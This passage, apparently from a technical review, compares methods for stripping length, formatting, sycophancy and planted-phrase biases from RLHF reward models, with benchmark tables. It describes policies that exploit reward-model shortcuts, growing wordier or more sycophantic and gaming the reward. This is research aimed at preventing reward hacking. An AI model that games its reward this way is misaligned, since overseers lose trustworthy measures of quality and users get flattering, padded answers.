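maximise: information in the reward model's prediction about the preference − λ × information in the prediction about the bias label

For length, DIR's bias label records whether the preferred response is longer. DIR trains a small classifier to predict this label from the difference between the reward model's internal states for the two responses. It also trains the reward model to predict preferences while making the label harder for the classifier to predict. Unlike ODIN's correlation penalty, this can also remove nonlinear relationships. But every training pair needs the label, so the bias must be known in advance.

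*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* directly compares the two approaches. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to some of the training responses, then tested the reward models on pairs where only the worse response had the phrase. In three of their settings, 70% of the training pairs with the phrase had it in the preferred response. Averaged over those settings, accuracy was 81.8% for an ordinary reward model, 85.9% for InfoRM, which uses compression without knowing the bias, and 86.6% for DIR, which is given the bias. Knowing the bias added less than a point. The phrase is a fixed four-word string, so this result is weak evidence about more complicated forms of flattery.

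DIR nearly eliminated a preference for formatting. The bold version of a response won 89.0% of comparisons under ordinary training and 51.2% with DIR, while the list version won 92.5% and 52.0%. DIR had less effect on length, reducing the correlation between length and score from 0.53 to 0.47. A policy trained with the length-corrected reward averaged 679 tokens, down from the baseline's 754, and won 54.3% of comparisons against the baseline.

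Correcting for two biases at once worked less well than correcting for each alone. With the phrase in 40% of the training data, DIR raised accuracy on the misleading pairs from 82.6% to 88.6% when it targeted only the phrase, but to 84.4% when it also targeted length. With the phrase in 80% of the data, also targeting length lowered accuracy by only about one point. The comparison doesn't test a model corrected for length alone on these pairs, which would have shown what happens to a bias that DIR does not target.

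InfoRM's results with trained policies are inconsistent. In DIR's tests, policies trained with InfoRM scored about the same as the baseline over nine benchmarks. In another group's experiment on school and competition maths, described below, accuracy fell from 66.9% before reinforcement learning to 48.0% afterwards, even though the policy was doing well by the reward model's scores. Both groups were promoting competing methods, and poor settings could explain some of the fall.

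### Separating quality from everything else

Ng and colleagues give mathematical guarantees for two situations. In one, a measurement of the bias is available, and their method recovers all the features of a response that are independent of that measurement, provided the measurement is strongly enough related to the spurious features. Requiring independence can exclude real quality. If the measurement is length and thorough answers tend to be longer, thoroughness is not independent of length, so the method discards thoroughness too.

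The second guarantee needs no measurement of the bias. It relies on several annotators who judge responses by different sets of features, and it treats the features they all use as the core ones. In their example, one annotator uses features 1 to 4 and another uses features 3 to 5, so the method would recover features 3 and 4. Besides technical assumptions, including that each annotator's reward is a linear function of the features, this requires that:

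- every annotator's judgement depends on all the core features;
- no spurious feature influences every annotator.

These conditions are hard to satisfy together. Among 100 annotators, one person indifferent to length is enough for the method to identify length as spurious, but one who never checks facts is also enough for it to exclude accuracy. If all 100 prefer confident answers, the method cannot distinguish confidence from quality.

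The experiments cover only the first situation. On a dataset with the planted phrase "Yes, you are right.", the method's worst accuracy across test conditions was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model. On shoe reviews where praise went with mentions of colour and criticism with mentions of size, the figures were 60% and 31%. Random scores gave 49% on both, so even the improved models were not very accurate. The main experiments use small language models and no trained policy.

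Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, propose a method that needs neither a bias measurement nor separate data from different annotators. CausalRM divides the reward model's internal state into a causal part, which determines the score, and a non-causal part. Its loss is

preference loss + compression of both parts + reconstruction error − adversary's loss

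with a weight on each term after the first. The reconstruction error ensures that the two parts together retain the original information. The adversary is a small model that tries to predict the preference from the non-causal part, and the rest of the network learns to make it fail.

This objective seems to put shortcuts in the wrong part. If longer responses usually win, length helps the adversary, so training pushes length out of the non-causal part. The reconstruction term requires the network to keep length somewhere, so it ends up in the causal part, where it can affect the score. Only compression, as in InfoRM, works against this. The two parts are named for what the researchers intend them to hold, but the loss does not distinguish a shortcut from a core feature that predicts the preference equally well.

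CausalRM nevertheless did well in the researchers' tests. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected training responses, then inserted it into the test responses regardless of quality. Compared with models trained and tested on clean data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM. On maths solutions, CausalRM's average score also varied very little with length. The researchers chose both biases, which were already familiar, but did not specify them in the method.

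They also trained policies with each reward model. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers on maths problems like those in training and on five other collections.

| Training | Similar problems | Other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 74.0% | 89.6% |

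GoalRM, which also needs no list of biases, trains the reward model to represent the goal that a good response reaches. It came within 1.5 points of CausalRM, so most of the improvement over the ordinary reward model does not depend on dividing the internal state in two. For conversations, another language model preferred the CausalRM policy in 54.8% of comparisons and the ordinary policy in 12.1%. That judge may share some of the reward model's biases, so the maths results are stronger evidence.

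### Choosing corrections from a fixed list

BiasReducer chooses new corrections for each dataset, but always from the same seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. It first trains a small network to track these attributes in the reward model's internal state, using measured differences between responses and, for most attributes, deliberate rewrites. If the score is *w* · *h* plus a constant, and *C* is the direction in which the internal state *h* varies with an attribute, the correction is

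new *w* = *w* − λ (*w* · *C* / *C* · *C*) *C*

Setting λ to 1 removes the score's dependence on that direction, as in Fein and colleagues' method. For each attribute, the researchers choose the correction strength that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference data by more than 2 points. For a new dataset, the method uses the responses but not the preferences. It ranks the attributes by how closely they follow the scores and how much each correction would change the scores, then combines up to four corrections.

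The method can therefore identify which known bias matters in a new dataset, but it cannot discover a new kind of bias. If the main problem were triple spaces, it could still only select from the same seven attributes. The table gives average accuracy for five reward models.

| Test | Original | Fine-tuning based on RRM | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
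| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

In RM-Bench-Hard, the better response always has the plainer style. In Arena-StyleConflict, it is always shorter and never more heavily formatted. A reward model that preferred short, plain responses would do well on both. This matters because BiasReducer allows λ values up to 2, and any value above 1 reverses the score's dependence on the direction *C*.

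A version that applies one correction per dataset gained 15.7 points on Arena-StyleConflict, or 12.6 points with λ fixed at 1. For two of the five reward models, though, λ = 1 gave only about a quarter of the gain. Stronger corrections may have removed a preference that the learned direction captured incompletely or created a preference for brevity. A one-sided test cannot distinguish these explanations.

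JudgeBiasBench is more informative about unlisted biases because it covers appeals to authority, emotional tone and concreteness, which are not among the seven attributes. But the only reported result is a pooled average, so the 6.9-point gain could come from length, sycophancy and other biases that the method targets directly.

The researchers also trained two small policies with an original and a corrected reward model, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge responses to 100 new prompts. For Qwen3-4B, the share of needlessly wordy responses was 53% before training, 74% after training with the original reward and 58% with the corrected one. The corresponding shares of sycophantic responses were 6%, 8% and 4%, so the last two differ by only four responses. Judged quality was slightly higher with the correction. The published results leave out the judge's findings on unsupported confidence, the feature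 most relevant to Lamparth and colleagues' concern that correcting for length can make a policy sound more certain.

*HARVE* (2026) describes a related method that removes several directions at once. This may suit biases such as sycophancy, which Fein and colleagues could not capture with one direction. The method learns the directions from pairs of good and exploitative responses for selected kinds of exploit, so somebody must first identify those kinds and find examples. Its benchmark has 1,203 pairs covering 13 patterns. All the testing was on reward models, eight of which showed severe failures on particular patterns.

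### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and uses the average, or sometimes the lowest score. Nobody has to describe a bias, because the method relies on different models making different mistakes. If the errors of *k* models each have variance *s*² and every pair of models has error correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

*s*² (ρ + (1 − ρ) / *k*)

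Averaging five reward models whose errors are uncorrelated reduces the error variance to a fifth of a single model's. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the variance is still 60% of a single model's, and adding more models cannot reduce it below 50%.

The formula applies to errors that vary around zero. Averaging does not shrink a bias that every model shares. Suppose five reward models each add between 0.4 and 0.6 points for every 100 extra tokens. Their average still adds about 0.5 points per 100 tokens, and the lowest of the five scores also rises with length if the responses are otherwise equal. If only one of the five models rewards triple spaces, averaging cuts that reward to a fifth, and taking the lowest score can remove it completely.

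Reward models trained on the same preferences are likely to learn the same shortcuts, including ones nobody has noticed. Using different training data should help, since Lamparth and colleagues found that reward models can differ even in whether they score longer or shorter responses higher. But if annotators everywhere favour confident answers, different datasets will contain the same bias.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) summarises earlier experiments as showing that ensembles can slow a policy's exploitation of the reward but not prevent it. Liu and colleagues reach the same conclusion from some of the same work. The adversarial method instead also trains the reward model on responses that fool it. The researchers report that this makes the reward model more robust and produces better policies. Such responses can be useful even if nobody can identify which feature fooled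 the model, but someone or something still has to recognise that the model misjudged them.

### What each method was given and tested on

Even the tests that cover a broader set of biases use fixed responses, so they cannot show what a policy will do after optimisation. The last column shows where researchers also examined responses from trained policies.

| Method | What must be supplied | Biases tested | Policy-trained outputs checked |
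|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | Ordinary preference data | Length and a planted phrase; seven judge biases, pooled, in another group's test | Yes, for length and quality |
| CROME | A language model's list of core qualities | 23 kinds of edit, none used in training | No, only selection among responses |
| InfoRM | Ordinary preference data | Length and planted phrases, in other groups' tests | Yes, with conflicting results |
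| DIR | A bias label for every pair | Length, a planted phrase, bold text and lists | Yes, for length and quality after length correction |
| Ng and colleagues, with a bias measurement | A measurement of the bias | A planted phrase; colour and size in reviews | No |
| Ng and colleagues, without one | Annotators who share the core features but no shortcut | None | No |
| CausalRM | Ordinary preference data | Length and a planted phrase | Yes, for correct answers and judged preference |
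| BiasReducer | Seven named attributes and responses from the new dataset | Length and style; seven judge biases, pooled | Yes, for quality, wordiness and sycophancy |
| Ensembles | Several reward models with different errors | Exploitation in general | Yes, it slowed but did not stop |
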